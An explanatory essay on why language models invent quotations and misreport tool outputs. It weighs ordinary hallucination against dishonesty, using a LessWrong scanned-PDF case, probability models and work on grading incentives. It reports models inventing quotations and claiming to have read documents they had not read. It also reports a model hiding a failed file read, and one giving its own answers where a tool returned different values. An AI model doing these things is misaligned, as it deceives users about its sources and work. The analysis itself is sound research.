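# Invented quotations and misreported tool outputs in language models: a separate kind of hallucination, or the same kind under stronger prompting?

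## What is in dispute, and the terms it needs

A large language model is a computer program that writes text by predicting, one small piece at a time, what is likely to come next. The text is usually fluent and sometimes false, and a fluent falsehood is commonly called a "hallucination". Examples include a wrong date, a court case that never took place, and a reference to an article that nobody wrote. Some hallucinations are about a particular source. A user uploads a document and asks for a quotation, and the model gives a sentence that isn't in the document. Or a programmer has a model run a command, and the model describes output that the command never produced. A *source report* is a statement of what a particular document, web page, image or command output contains.

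Researchers and users disagree about why language models invent quotations and misreport tool outputs. One view is that these errors differ from other hallucinations only in degree, because the same process produces them all and the text in front of the model just shapes these more strongly. The other view is that they differ in kind, because the model has signs that the source is missing and reports on it anyway, which suggests a separate process.

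According to the OECD incident entry *Nonfiction Book on AI Contains Fabricated Quotes Generated by AI Tools* (2026), Steven Rosenbaum's book *The Future of Truth* contained several fabricated or misattributed quotations from ChatGPT and Claude. The entry, whose summary is AI-generated, adds that Rosenbaum has acknowledged the errors and is working to correct them.

People have disagreed about what to call these outputs since soon after ChatGPT's release. In January 2023, a contributor to The Scholarly Kitchen (2023), a blog about academic publishing, asked ChatGPT for the source of a study it had attributed to the American Association for the Advancement of Science. ChatGPT then retracted its claim about the study. The contributor wondered whether it had lied to him, which would require knowing that the claim was false. Three months later, Willison's *We need to tell people ChatGPT will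 lie to them* defended using the word "lie" to warn the public, despite objections from readers that a machine cannot lie deliberately.

### The scanned PDF

In late 2025 Adrià Garriga-Alonso argued in a post on the discussion forum LessWrong, *Alignment will happen by default; what's next?*, that AI systems were turning out to follow their developers' intentions and that prompting alone rarely makes them dishonest. A commenter replied that models lied to him every day, and gave invented quotations as an example. He often asked models for excerpts from articles in support of a claim so that he could double-check it.

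When asked for a specific case, he linked a conversation in which he had tried to get quotations from a big PDF, a scan of a *Harper's* article by Sam Adams about American estimates of Vietcong strength. He said ChatGPT invented basically every quotation. When he stressed that he wanted actual quotations, it invented more.

Another commenter saw only hallucination here. Models often invent the results of outside programs, this commenter pointed out, even when there is no particular person in the conversation to please. If a model invents the output of a weather service, the invention will look like a weather report. Likewise, an invented passage from a PDF will look like something the PDF might contain given the conversation so far, and so like what the user asked for. On this view, the good fit can be explained without a motive, so by Occam's razor there is no need to suppose that the model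 is lying.

The user made two complaints, and the banana bread argument addresses only the first. He objected that the quotations looked exactly like answers that would have earned a high reward in training had they been real. If ordinary hallucination produces such fitting inventions anyway, how well they fit is not evidence of an effort to please. He also thought it very likely that the model "knew" that it could not properly read the file, or that its quotations were invented, and had kept this from him. The argument does not address this second complaint, because a model could produce the same quotations with or without some internal sign that it could not read the file.

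The user put that complaint in a testable form. He had used a model that writes out intermediate reasoning before it replies. He bet that this reasoning trace, if anyone could see it, would show the model finding that it could not read the file, trying other routes, and finally answering anyway.

Other people tried the same file. One of them, probably Garriga-Alonso (a later comment credits "Adria" with posting the link to it), pasted the prompt into several versions of ChatGPT. The free version immediately returned a message that it could not read the file, because the file lacked optical character recognition (OCR), the step that turns a picture of a page into text. The paid version, in its automatic setting, gave one very short quotation that is in the article. When the tester asked for a longer one, it returned a message that it could not read the PDF. ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking gave the same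 short quotation without any warning.

In that last rerun he could also inspect the trace, which showed that the quotation came from a web search. After he insisted on a longer one, the trace recorded failed attempts at text recognition, then a search for another copy of the article, a redirect loop, a snippet of about 200 words from a CIA archive entry, and some deliberation over a rule that capped quotations at 25 words. The model then gave a second short quotation, which was also genuine and also came from somewhere other than the PDF. Another commenter ran the prompt through GPT-5.1 Thinking and through Codex, OpenAI's coding tool, and received two longer passages, but did not check either against the article.

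The trace supports about half of the user's bet. The model failed to read the file, looked for a workaround, and left the failure out of its reply. However, the trace contains no invention, because the search succeeded, and it comes from a different run from the one that produced the false quotations. A trace is also generated text and may be an incomplete record of the computation behind the answer. The reruns do show how much the outcome varies. Given the same file and prompt, one version of the product openly disclosed the failure and another didn't mention it.

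### What the model has in front of it

Whether a model "knew" that it could not read a file depends first on what reached it. Models work on tokens, which are words or fragments of words. Given the tokens so far, the network computes a probability for every token in its vocabulary. A program picks one, usually by a weighted random draw, appends it, and runs the network again. The *context* is all the text before the point where the model is writing: instructions, user messages, material from files, and the model's own earlier words. The *conditional distribution* is the set of probabilities that the model gives to every possible continuation, given that context. For a continuation made of the tokens w₁ to wₙ and a context c, the probability is a product:

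P(w₁, …, wₙ | c) = P(w₁ | c) × P(w₂ | c, w₁) × … × P(wₙ | c, w₁, …, wₙ₋₁)

Every factor after P(w₁ | c) depends on tokens the model has already written, so a false start becomes part of what later words have to fit. Similarly, the LessWrong user found that his results were much worse when he let a model make a sweeping claim and then asked for support than when he asked for sources and quotations from the start.

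*ChatGPT makes stuff up* (2023) concluded from this mechanism that all of ChatGPT's sentences are fictional, because no criterion of truth enters into them. That goes too far, since training can make true continuations more probable than false ones. The conclusion also does not help settle the present dispute, because an accurate quotation copied from a file and the sentence "I cannot read this file" both come from a conditional distribution too. Knowing that a model only predicts the next token does not explain how the network computes its probabilities, and in particular whether it forms an internal signal that the source is missing.

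File contents and command output reach the model only as text added to its context. A program written by the developer lists the available tools in the opening instructions. When the model writes a request in the agreed format (a *tool call*), the program pauses generation, runs the tool, and inserts the text it returns (the *tool result*) between markers that show where it came from. The model then continues writing. Training makes the continuation likely to agree with the tool result, but nothing in the prediction step guarantees it.

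With an uploaded PDF, the surrounding program typically extracts the text stored in the file. A scan may store only pictures of pages, so the extraction comes back empty or garbled unless a further step recognises the letters. The failure is *signalled* if the tool reports that it found no readable text, and *unsignalled* if it reports success but returns nothing usable, leaving the absence of text as the model's only clue. The trace from the rerun mentions "inconsistent feedback" from the tools, which suggests something between the two. The commenters argued about what the model knew in the original conversation without first establishing what its tools had returned there. This matters because a false quotation is much harder to explain as mere confusion if an error message stood directly above it.

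### Answers without a source, and sources misreported

A *closed-book answer* draws on what the model learned in training, with no source in the context. The invented AAAS study was one example. *ChatGPT makes stuff up* describes another, in which its author asked ChatGPT for the main ideas of his book *Confronting Evil in History*. The book came out in October 2022, but the model's training texts ended in 2021. ChatGPT still gave him a detailed description of the contents in January 2023, then a non-answer in later weeks. With no text of the book and no failed attempt to fetch it with a tool, the model had only the title, the request and extensive training on summaries of similar books.

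The PDF case differs from this because the user asked about an actual file, but its text apparently never reached the model. Filling such a gap with plausible invented content is *confabulation*. The term applies whether or not the model is aware of the gap.

A model can also misreport a source it has received. Some of these errors are copying slips, such as a dropped word or two swapped digits, but others look less like slips. The developer Seuros built a fake "quantum calculator" that returned wrong answers on purpose. Asked to use it for 10 + 5, the model called the tool, received 57, and gave the result of the calculation as 15. For 100 × 2, the tool returned 242 and the model gave 200. When Seuros asked for both results again, the model repeated 15 and 200 and added a note that the tool responses had been 57 and 242. Two calculations in a homemade test are weak evidence of how often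 this happens, but they show that a model can misreport a source that is in its context. Here the model gave the correct answers, which it knew from training, instead of the tool's output.

DeLong's *The LLM-Generating Machine Underneath the Dining-Room Side-Table Hallucinates Again* gives an example from everyday use. A scheduled script on his computer produced a correct status line, which a model was supposed to pass on. According to the diagnosis DeLong reproduces, the model instead announced a newly finished document, apparently by presenting an old file in its context as new, and the job's logs held dozens of similar embellishments. The proposed fix was to send the script's output directly, without the model.

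These classes depend on what was in the context when the model wrote, which readers often can't tell from the reply alone. A line from a well-known article may come from the uploaded file, a web search, or training. In *LLM Hallucination Seems Like a Very Big Problem, Not a Mere Speedbump*, deBoer found that GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Flash readily invented sources when he asked for quotations on very specific questions. To a reader, such answers look as if they came from a search, whether or not the model ran one.

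### Three senses of "qualitatively different"

People who call invented quotations qualitatively different from other hallucinations can mean at least three things, and the LessWrong thread slides between them.

They can mean that a different process runs inside the model. This strict sense of a difference in kind requires more than a warning somewhere in the context. The model would have to represent internally that the source is missing while it writes the quotation, and write it anyway. One participant in the thread denied this, holding that models know on reflection that a quotation is unreal but do not know it as they produce it. The note that Seuros received is consistent with that view, since it shows that the true tool results were available when the model answered a later question, but not what happened when it wrote "15". The user replied that models asked for the source of a false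 quotation usually defend it by citing an invented one. That is weaker evidence than it looks, because the false quotation is by then part of the context, and an invented source is a natural continuation of it. Researchers can look for the representation more directly with a *probe*, a small classifier trained to read a property, such as whether a statement is true, from a model's internal activations.

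Calling these errors a separate kind can also mean that they respond differently to interventions. In one way they plainly do, since working text recognition would probably have fixed the PDF case but done nothing about the imaginary AAAS study. Both theories allow for that difference, though, because the same process will give better output when it gets better input. Interventions that target candour and leave the input unchanged are more informative. One commenter predicted that asking the model to check all the citations systematically would remove invented ones nearly every time, whereas the user had found that insisting on actual quotations produced more inventions. These instructions differ because a request to check lets the model find that a quotation is false, while a demand for real quotations asks it to produce more of them. Another participant suggested that failures of reliability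 should fade as models become more capable and that "misaligned lies" would probably get worse. If that is right, the choice of theory affects what developers should expect from the next generation of models.

The remaining sense concerns the wrong done to the reader. A false closed-book answer misinforms the reader about the world. A false source report does this too, but it also implies that the model looked at the source and found these words there. Quotation marks alone imply this, and sometimes the model's output states it explicitly. Clegg (2025), in *aier aier pants on fire*, retells how the writer Guinzberg asked ChatGPT to choose among her online articles and then asked whether it was really reading them. ChatGPT replied that it was reading "every word". She pointed out quotations that were not in her piece, and later output conceded that it had not read the piece. In deBoer's conversations,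 too, the apology for one invented source came with an assurance that the next was verified.

In the reruns of the PDF case, ChatGPT 5.1 Thinking returned genuine sentences from the article without having read the file. A user who had asked for quotations from the file would still have wrongly believed that the model had read it, and might have trusted its account of the rest. An invented quotation is worse still for someone who requests quotations to check a model's claims, as the LessWrong user did, because it makes both the claim and the check unreliable.

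Two errors can therefore differ in fault even if the same process produces them. The difference depends on what the reply asserts and whether the model ever received the source. A reader can check both in a transcript that includes the tool results, without any theory of the network's internals. A clerk who habitually stamps "seen and checked" on unread papers misleads the next reader just as a dishonest clerk does, though only the dishonest one is lying. Someone can accept the banana bread argument and still regard the invented quotation as a different sort of failure from a wrong date. Redwood Research's *Current AIs seem pretty misaligned to me* describes a similar pattern on very hard tasks, where output was quite often extremely misleading but, at least from Anthropic's models, contained no direct and obviously intentional lie.

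## Theory: how a prompt can make an invented quotation likely

People who think invented quotations differ from other hallucinations only in degree have a statistical explanation for why a model writes a quotation when its context doesn't contain the words. Writers with a source in front of them produced much of the text that models learn from, and a context with a missing source can look very much like that text.

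### Two situations behind the same words

Let x be the context and y a possible continuation, such as a quotation or an admission that the file is unreadable. Let z be a hidden situation, meaning a fact about how the text came about that the context does not settle. Here z has two values: either the writer had the source ("available") or the writer did not ("missing"). The probability of a continuation is then a weighted average over the two:

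P(y | x) = P(y | available, x) × P(available | x) + P(y | missing, x) × P(missing | x)

For any number of possible situations z, the probability of a continuation y given a context x is P(y | x) = Σ_z P(y | z, x) P(z | x), which statisticians call a mixture. A writer who has the source will very probably quote it, and an honest writer who lacks it will not. If P(z | x) is close to 1 for the situation in which the writer has the source, a quotation is the likely continuation, whether or not the context contains any text to copy.

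In training text, a source that was available to the writer is often missing from the context. A reviewer, for example, has usually read the report under review, but the review does not reproduce it. A model that learns to predict such reviews learns to make confident statements about a text that is not in its context.

### Why training text favours "available"

A quotation or paraphrase nearly always follows the words "the report states", because people who could not open the report seldom write them. Programs that collect web pages add to this imbalance, since they often drop images, linked documents and embedded text but keep the discussion of them.

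In *‘simulator’ framing and confusions about LLMs*, the AI safety researcher Beth Barnes gave this explanation for what she called "offscreen text hallucination", in which a model writes as if its prompt contained a text that isn't there. Her example prompt introduces a blog post about language models but includes only the title, "The Future Of NLP", followed by a question about what the post says on the history of the field. The completion describes what the post "mentions" about decades of rapid progress. One reader replied that the prompt would have fooled him too, because he would have assumed he was supposed to invent the contents.

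Barnes also had a less ambiguous case in mind, where the prompt shows commands for downloading a page and their output, which is blank or an error. The model describes the page anyway. A commenter who had discussed the matter with her admitted to having pictured commands that would have failed if run, with no output shown. The difference is important for the theory because x contains evidence for "missing" only in Barnes's version.

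The same commenter argued for a difference of degree, using the example of a prompt that contains an article about coffee and ends by asking what the article says about Hogwarts. To answer correctly, the model has to favour a situation in which the article is complete and somebody asked about Hogwarts anyway, which is rare. More often, part of the text is missing, the subject has changed, or the reader may answer from general knowledge. The commenter called such errors only "quantitatively different" from others, because information in the prompt is a stronger way of shifting the weights on these situations.

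Film reviews show the same selection effect. In *You’re not a simulation, ’cause you’re hallucinating*, a forum post from February 2023, a model wrote reviews of nonexistent films in the voices of characters known for their truthfulness. A faithful simulation of such a character should admit to not knowing the film. But people who have not seen a film rarely publish a review of it, so a model predicting published reviews is likely to give that admission a low probability.

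Barnes made a related point about outputs that nobody has ever produced, such as the result of a very expensive experiment. A model prompted for such a result may predict what a person would have made up, because made-up versions are more likely to appear in a training set. The same problem arises on a small scale when a transcript shows a command and leaves room for its output.

### How far a failure message moves the odds

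Bayes' rule describes how new evidence changes the weights. The posterior odds equal the prior odds multiplied by the likelihood ratio, which is how many times more likely the evidence is in one situation than in the other. The numbers in the following example are invented.

Suppose that before any tool result arrives, the odds are 99:1 in favour of "available". The tool then returns an error message that is 1,000 times more likely if the source is missing. The odds fall to 99:1,000, so the probability of "available" is about 9%. If the tool instead returns an empty result that is only 5 times more likely if the source is missing, the odds fall to about 20:1, and the probability of "available" is still about 95%.

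Suppose also that the model writes a quotation 90% of the time in the "available" situation and 2% of the time in the "missing" one. The mixture formula then gives the chance of a quotation in each case. The last row adds a false statement by the model itself, which the next part explains.

| What the context contains | Odds, available to missing | Probability of "available" | Chance of a quotation |
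|---|---|---|---|
| No sign either way | 99:1 | 99% | 89% |
| Empty result | 19.8:1 | 95% | 86% |
| Error message | 0.099:1 | 9% | 10% |
| Error message, then "I have opened the file" | 1.98:1 | 66% | 60% |

An empty result is weak evidence of failure because it has many other causes. Many commands print nothing when they succeed, and a scraped page that is missing an image often goes on to describe it. The theory therefore predicts many more inventions when a failure gives no error signal than when it gives one. Experiments are needed to measure how large the ratios are in real models.

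The user's request is also evidence about whether the document is available. People usually ask for quotations from documents they believe to be readable, so asking for quotations suggests that the document is available, and insisting on them may suggest it more strongly. That would explain why the LessWrong user got more invented quotations when he stressed that he wanted actual ones. This is a guess about one conversation, but it doesn't require the model to have a motive.

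### When the model's own words count as evidence

Suppose that after the error message the model still writes "I have opened the file". From a human writer, that sentence would be good evidence that the file was available, since people seldom write it about a file they could not open. If a writer who has the source is 20 times more likely to write it than one who does not, the odds of "available" rise from about 0.1:1 to about 2:1, and the probability rises from 9% to 66%. The model's next prediction uses the sentence as evidence in this way, even though the sentence came from a random draw and nothing about the file has changed.

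Ortega, Kunesch and colleagues (2021), in the DeepMind report *Shaking the foundations*, call this error a self-delusion. In their smallest example, one box holds a prize and another holds a frog. An expert who knows where the prize is always opens the right box, and a model learns from records of the expert's choices. While the model is only watching, it can safely infer where the prize is from the expert's choice. If it has to choose a box itself without knowing where the prize is, it picks at random. It then makes the same inference from its own choice and becomes certain that its box holds the prize, although the correct probability is one half.

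The mistake lies in one factor of Bayes' rule. Write θ for the position of the prize, a for the choice of box and o for what is found inside. Conditioning on the choice gives

P(θ | a, o) ∝ P(θ) × P(a | θ) × P(o | θ, a)

where ∝ means "is proportional to". If the model made the choice itself without knowing θ, the choice carries no information about θ, and the middle factor has to go:

P(θ | do(a), o) ∝ P(θ) × P(o | θ, a)

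In causal inference, the notation do(a) means that somebody set the value a rather than observed it. In the file example, this correction removes the factor of 20 and leaves "available" at 9% after the false sentence.

In another example from Ortega and colleagues, a model imitates an expert on a gambling machine with five arms, the first of which pays out most often. In one run where the model treated its past choices as evidence, it pulled the third arm in 19 of 20 rounds, although that arm paid out only five times. In the runs where it treated its past choices as interventions, it explored more widely and found the best arm.

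The same report extends the argument to language models. Words from the user are observations and words from the model are interventions, but a network that has only learned to predict text treats both alike. This error matters little if the observations are very informative about the hidden situation, but can matter a great deal if they are ambiguous. With the invented numbers, the false sentence would raise the probability of "available" only to 0.2% after an error message a million times more likely under "missing", but from 95% to 99.7% after an empty result.

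Self-conditioning can raise the probability of "available" from 9% to 66% without making invention more common overall. Suppose the model writes "I have opened the file" 80% of the time under "available" and 4% of the time under "missing", which gives the ratio of 20. After the error message, about 11% of runs will contain the sentence, and in those the probability of "available" rises to 66%. In the other 89% it drops to 2%, so the average is still 9%. Recovery becomes less likely, because a model that has written the sentence is now more likely than not to carry on to a quotation, whereas with the correction it would usually have backed out. The overall rate goes up only if something else makes the model write the sentence, such as a trained habit of opening every reply with an assurance.

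Several experiments confirm that errors in the context lead to more errors, though none involved missing files. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, gave models a dictionary of words and numbers, asked them to keep a running sum, and planted wrong answers in the record of earlier turns. The more wrong answers they planted, the less accurate the models were at turn 100. Larger models were no less affected, but models that reason before answering were unaffected. In *Pigeonholing* (2026), seven open-weight models took a multiple-choice test, and more than 75% of their wrong choices repeated a wrong answer already in the context. The models also became more confident after seeing an answer in the context, whether it was right or wrong.

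*PHRBench* (2026) is weaker evidence for self-conditioning, because its false premises came from the prompt. Across 18 models, these premises reduced accuracy by an average of 7.7 percentage points compared with true ones, and models rarely both identified the false premise and reached the right answer. In Ortega and colleagues' terms, a premise from the prompt is an observation, so a model that gives it some credence isn't making the error in the boxes example.

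A result in *Contextual Drag* (2026) fits the theory less easily. The experiment gave models a wrong draft solution to an arithmetic puzzle and kept only the runs in which the model explicitly and correctly judged the draft wrong. GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse than it did without a draft, while Nemotron models partly recovered. If the draft did harm because the models treated it as evidence, correctly rejecting it should have removed most of the harm. In some models, then, erroneous text still influences later text after the model has explicitly judged it wrong.

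The assumption that a network treats its own words like anybody else's also needs qualifying. Asvin G. and Lindsey (2026), in *From Simulation to Enaction*, compared base models, which have only learned to predict text, with versions trained further as assistants. They measured entropy, the spread of the conditional distribution. In the assistant versions it was three to four times lower on the model's own text than on text from elsewhere, while in the base version of Llama-3.1-70B it was nearly the same for both. This shows that the assistant versions are more confident about what comes next in their own text. It does not by itself show that they discount their own words as evidence, though a model that recognises its own words could in principle do so. The study did not test contexts in which the model's words alternate with tool results.

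### Convincing form, arbitrary content

So far the formula has dealt with the kind of reply a model gives. What a quotation will contain is a separate matter. A continuation can be split into its form f and the particular value v that fills it:

P(f, v | x) = P(f | x) × P(v | f, x)

When a user asks for an account balance after a banking tool has failed, the context can fix the form of the answer almost completely, including the currency sign, the two decimal places and the polite sentence around them, but it does not supply the number. If a million values are equally plausible, about 20 bits of information are missing (one bit is the answer to a yes-or-no question whose two answers are equally likely), and a guess has a one in a million chance of being correct. A stranger's birthday has 365 possibilities, or 8.5 bits. The invented balance is therefore far less likely to be right than the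 guessed birthday, even though it will look more authoritative.

Quotations are harder to guess correctly than they appear. Even if the context narrowed each word of a 25-word passage to two equally plausible choices, there would be about 33 million possible passages. An article's title, subject and date help the model find the right register, but they help very little with the exact words.

Stronger conditioning makes an invention fit the prompt better without making it more accurate, so a separate process isn't needed to explain inventions that fit very well but are very often wrong. Source reports should also be wrong more often than closed-book answers when the content is private or obscure, because the model can't have learned it in training. A model may still quote a line from a famous speech correctly even when the upload failed.

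A model without the source may give the same invented figure when someone repeats the request, and this is more likely with an assistant than with a base model. Asvin G. and Lindsey sampled 50 replies to each of several open requests, such as to think of a food, and the assistant version of the model chose the same few topics far more often than the base version did.

### Two formal accounts

Several theories build on the mixture formula. *Single LLM Debate, MoLaCE* (2025) uses it to describe how a question's phrasing biases the answer, and *Hallucination as Commitment Failure* (2026) applies a version of it to the concept a model is about to name. Two other papers define hallucination within such a theory or derive when one will happen.

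Jesson, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Estimating the Hallucination Rate of Generative AI*, study prompts that consist of worked examples followed by a new question, such as news items labelled "Sports" or "Business" followed by an unlabelled one. They assume that a hidden mechanism generated the examples and that the model draws its answer from a posterior predictive distribution, an average over all possible mechanisms weighted by how well each fits the examples. They define a hallucination as an answer that is improbable under the true mechanism. More exactly, they choose for each mechanism a set of answers whose total probability is at least 1 − ε, for some small ε, and count any answer outside the set as a hallucination.

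Because the true mechanism can't be observed, the paper estimates a *posterior hallucination rate*, averaged over the mechanisms that the examples leave open. The model generates further examples, which stand in for fuller knowledge of the mechanism. The procedure then checks how often answers to the original prompt are improbable given the longer list. On artificial regression problems, the estimate followed the true rate closely but was somewhat low. With Llama-2-7B, it matched the error rate on three language tasks but not on three others, where the model did little better than chance.

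The file example shows a limit of this measure. In a simplified version, a writer with the source always quotes it and a writer without it always admits the failure. If p is the model's probability of "available", the posterior hallucination rate is 2p(1 − p). After the empty result this rate is about 9%, although the model will invent a quotation 95% of the time. After the error message it is 16%, against a true rate of 9%. The measure therefore ranks the more dangerous case as safer, because it is calculated from the model's own p, which is close to 1 after the empty result even though the source is unavailable. Jesson and colleagues did not study this setting, but the result agrees with their warning that the method only works where the model's distribution approximates the real one.

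Hu, Tong and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Why Language Models Hallucinate*, ask when a frequent association from training will defeat the answer that the prompt supports. Their hidden variable is a pair made up of a cue in the prompt (a "key", k) and a task that the cue calls up (t). One of their examples is a car wash 50 metres away. Many models advise walking there, because short distances usually go with walking, even though the car has to come along. Write π for how often a pair occurs in training, an asterisk for the correct path and the subscript s for the shortcut. Their theorem on shortcut dominance states that, approximately,

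P(yₛ | x) / P(y* | x) ≥ [π(kₛ, tₛ) / π(k*, t*)] × [P(yₛ | x; kₛ, tₛ) / P(y* | x; k*, t*)]

The ratio of wrong to right answers is thus at least the ratio of the two frequencies, times a factor for how reliably each path leads to its answer. A second theorem shows that whenever the shortcut makes the wrong answer more likely than the right one, the distance between the model's distribution and the ideal one is at least half the sum of two margins. The first is how much more probable the wrong answer is under the model, and the second is how much more probable the right answer is under the ideal distribution.

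The first theorem rests on the drastic assumption that the rest of the prompt favours neither path. In the file example this amounts to a likelihood ratio of 1, so the odds would stay at 99:1 whatever the tool returned. Hu and colleagues also sketch a more general version, in which the evidence may shift the odds by a limited factor but a large enough imbalance in training still outweighs it. The empty result fits this version, since a factor of 5 cannot overturn odds of 99:1.

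Their experiments support part of this. In 2,925 questions, models had to decide which of two similar scientists fitted a description containing one decisive fact. Given only the names, the eight model settings erred between 2.5% and 37.2% of the time. With both scientists' profiles in the prompt, the worst error rate was 3.4% and six settings made no errors. Missing knowledge does not explain most of the failures. In 61% of the cases where Claude Sonnet 4.6 with little thinking chose the wrong scientist, it had correctly answered two separate questions about the relevant facts.

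However, models made fewer errors when the wrong scientist was the more famous of the two, so Hu and colleagues conclude that the shortcut must be a specific association, such as one between a person and a prize, rather than plain frequency. They had no access to the training data to check this. They also state that they did not observe the posterior over paths and that their study does not cover open-ended fabrication. Their work makes the mixture account somewhat plausible as a theory of invented quotations but does not test it on any.

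### Is "only conditioning" a claim at all?

One objection is that the mixture formula is true of every model, including a dishonest one. Whatever a model writes is drawn from some P(y | x), and the laws of probability allow anyone to split that distribution over hidden situations after the fact. Jesson and colleagues similarly acknowledge in a footnote that when the possible data are finite, a suitable hidden mechanism always exists under mild conditions, because the list of probabilities can itself serve as the mechanism. In their view, the real assumption is that the model approximates the corresponding posterior predictive.

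The formula fits models that produce invented quotations for different reasons, and "only conditioning" describes them all. In the file example, the chance of a quotation after the empty result was 86% because the model put 95% on "available". A second model could put only 9% on "available" and still have an 86% chance of producing a quotation, because it writes one 86% of the time even in the "missing" situation. The first model's error is in its estimate of the situation. The second model's estimate is nearly right, but it reports on the source anyway, which is what the difference-of-kind view alleges.

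In these terms, the disagreement is about which factor is large, P(available | x) or P(quotation | missing, x). It is an empirical question only if the weights correspond to something in the network. Barnes, whose explanation from stripped web pages is a main support for the difference-of-degree view, nonetheless expected a difference inside the model. She argued that copying a quotation from earlier in the context and inventing one are quite different operations for the network, and that it would be surprising if nobody could tell which was happening. That is compatible with a common origin in training. So one way to make the "only conditioning" claim testable is to predict that invented quotations and ordinary false answers share an internal process, and to look for that process.

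A second way is to predict that both kinds of error respond to evidence in the same way. Under Bayes' rule, the effects of independent pieces of evidence on the odds multiply. Suppose an empty result divides the odds by 5, and a user's remark that the upload seemed to fail divides them by 30. If the odds of "available" start at 99:1, the remark alone would lower its probability to 77%, and the two together should lower it to 40%. If the two together had no more effect than the remark alone, that would count against the theory. The same arithmetic should apply to closed-book answers, where hints that a book does not exist should reduce invented summaries of it. Models may not always follow this rule, since Jesson and colleagues cite work by Falck and colleagues that found several settings in which learning from examples in the prompt does not follow Bayesian inference.

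Such a prediction tests the theory only if the ratios are estimated independently of the behaviour they are meant to explain. A defender of the theory who could choose the ratios freely could fit any result. For example, if the model invents more when the user seems keener to have a quotation, the defender could treat that keenness as evidence that the file is readable. An experiment can prevent this by making the evidence decisive, for example by stating in the context that the file contains no text. The "available" situation then has almost no weight, so a model that still produces a quotation must be doing so in the "missing" situation.

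## Theory: what training rewards when a source is missing

After a model has learned to predict text, developers train it further, rewarding some replies over others. Models still invent quotations after this training, although nobody wants them to. Researchers at OpenAI have a theory of why false answers persist, but it needs some changes before it fits reports of what a source says.

### Why prediction alone produces false facts

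In *pretraining*, the first stage of training, a model learns to predict a very large body of text. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) shows that pretraining leads to false statements even if every training text is true.

Their proof compares writing true statements with recognising them. Imagine a test in which half of the statements are valid and the other half are errors picked at random. A language model can serve as the examinee if we count a statement as "valid" whenever the model gives it a probability above 1/|E|, where |E| is the number of possible errors. Let err be the chance that the model writes an error, and err_iiv its failure rate on this "is it valid" test. Then

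err ≥ 2 × err_iiv − |V|/|E| − δ

where |V| is the number of valid statements. The term |V|/|E| is small when there are many more ways to be wrong than right, as with a birthday, which has 364 wrong dates. The last term, δ, measures miscalibration: how far the total probability that the model gives to the statements above the threshold differs from their true share of the training distribution. Pretraining tends to make δ small, because a model with a large δ could reduce its training loss just by scaling those probabilities up or down.

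A good model can tell correct spellings from incorrect ones because spelling follows patterns, but birthdays follow no pattern, so it can't recognise a correct one it has never seen. For such arbitrary facts, the error rate should be at least roughly the share of training facts that appear exactly once. If 20% of the birthdays in the training text appear once, the pretrained model should get at least about 20% of birthdays wrong. The reasoning goes back to Alan Turing, who used the share of one-off observations in a sample to estimate the probability that the next observation will be new. *Calibrated Language Models Must Hallucinate* (2023), which presents an earlier version of the theory, treats references to nonexistent articles as errors of this type.

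The words in a user's private file are arbitrary facts that never appear in training. The bound does not determine how often a model will admit that it doesn't know them, because that depends on how often admissions of ignorance appear in similar places in the training text. *Don't hallucinations show that modern AIs are weak?* (If Anyone Builds It, 2025) describes the same selection effect in legal briefs, where text prediction reinforces invented citations more strongly than an admission of ignorance. Telling the model to say "I don't know" when it doesn't may not help, because the model can write like a lawyer who would admit ignorance but happens to know the cases. In the mixture formula, the instruction lowers the chance of a quotation when the source is missing, but does not lower the model's estimate that the source is available.

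### Why grading preserves the guesses

*Post-training* covers everything developers do after pretraining to turn a text predictor into an assistant. Kalai and colleagues argue that hallucinations persist after it because most tests give 1 point for a correct answer and 0 for anything else, including "I don't know". A guess with probability p of being right earns p points on average, so any guess with a chance above zero scores better on average than admitting ignorance. Nine of the ten popular benchmarks they examined grade this way.

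Ranking models by accuracy can favor one that makes far more errors. *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), the peer-reviewed version of the work, compares two OpenAI models on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. o4-mini answered nearly every question and got more than three quarters wrong. GPT-5-mini declined more often and made far fewer errors, but o4-mini scored slightly higher on accuracy.

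Benchmark scores are not training rewards. OpenAI's summary, *Why language models hallucinate*, acknowledges that evaluations do not directly cause hallucinations. The proposed link is that developers choose data, architectures and training methods based on the scores, and these choices tend to favor models that guess.

The remedy is to deduct t/(1 − t) points for a wrong answer, where t is the confidence that the examiner wants to see before the model answers. Answering then pays if

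p − (1 − p) × t/(1 − t) > 0

which holds exactly when p > t. For t = 0.5 the penalty is 1 point, for 0.75 it is 3, and for 0.9 it is 9. (The 2025 paper prints 2 for the middle case, which is a slip.) According to the lecture notes by Kalai, Horokh and Rizzo (2026), *Hallucinations and How to Mitigate Them*, Anthropic has used a score with a penalty of 1.

Kalai and colleagues want examiners to state the penalty in the question, so that a model can adjust to it. They tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5. They report that the models abstained more as the penalty rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 all four still scored below zero and would have done better by never answering. Stating the incentive in the prompt was therefore not enough to make the models follow it.

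Changing the reward during training has a stronger effect, though not always the intended one. *Rewarding Intellectual Humility Learning When Not To Answer In Large Language Models* (2026) found that moderate rewards for abstaining can significantly reduce wrong answers without a severe loss of performance, particularly in larger models. In *AI Alignment via Incentives and Correction* (2026), a model that earned 1 point for passing a task's tests and 0.1 for abstaining learned to abstain on 97.5% of tasks. With those rewards, abstaining is the better choice only when the chance of success is below 10%. Either nearly all the tasks were that hard for the model, or it learned to abstain even when trying would have earned more on average.

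Scott Alexander stated the guessing view most plainly in *Shameless Guesses, Not Hallucinations*, on his blog Astral Codex Ten. In his example, a pupil who knows nothing about the cotton gin could write that Thomas Edison invented it and cite a made-up book by a historian called John Smith. Most pupils would be too embarrassed to do this for a one-in-a-million chance of credit. Alexander argues that AIs have no shame and that their training rewards lucky guesses without punishing wrong ones. That is slightly too simple for pretraining, where any probability a model puts on a wrong name leaves less for the right one. But pretraining gives no credit for "I don't know" where the original text had a name.

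Alexander first meant to call these answers lies, because he thinks the model knows what it is doing. Friends talked him out of it, and he now stresses that the model has no better answer than "John Smith" and is giving its real best guess. This defence works less well when a file didn't load, because the model then has a better answer, which is that it could not read the file.

### When nobody opens the file

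Unlike a guessed birthday, an invented 25-word quotation has almost no chance of being right. If graders always checked quotations, inventing them would earn almost no reward, and even a very small penalty for false ones would make the expected reward negative. The guessing theory therefore gives very little reason to expect training to favour invented quotations, unless graders accept false ones.

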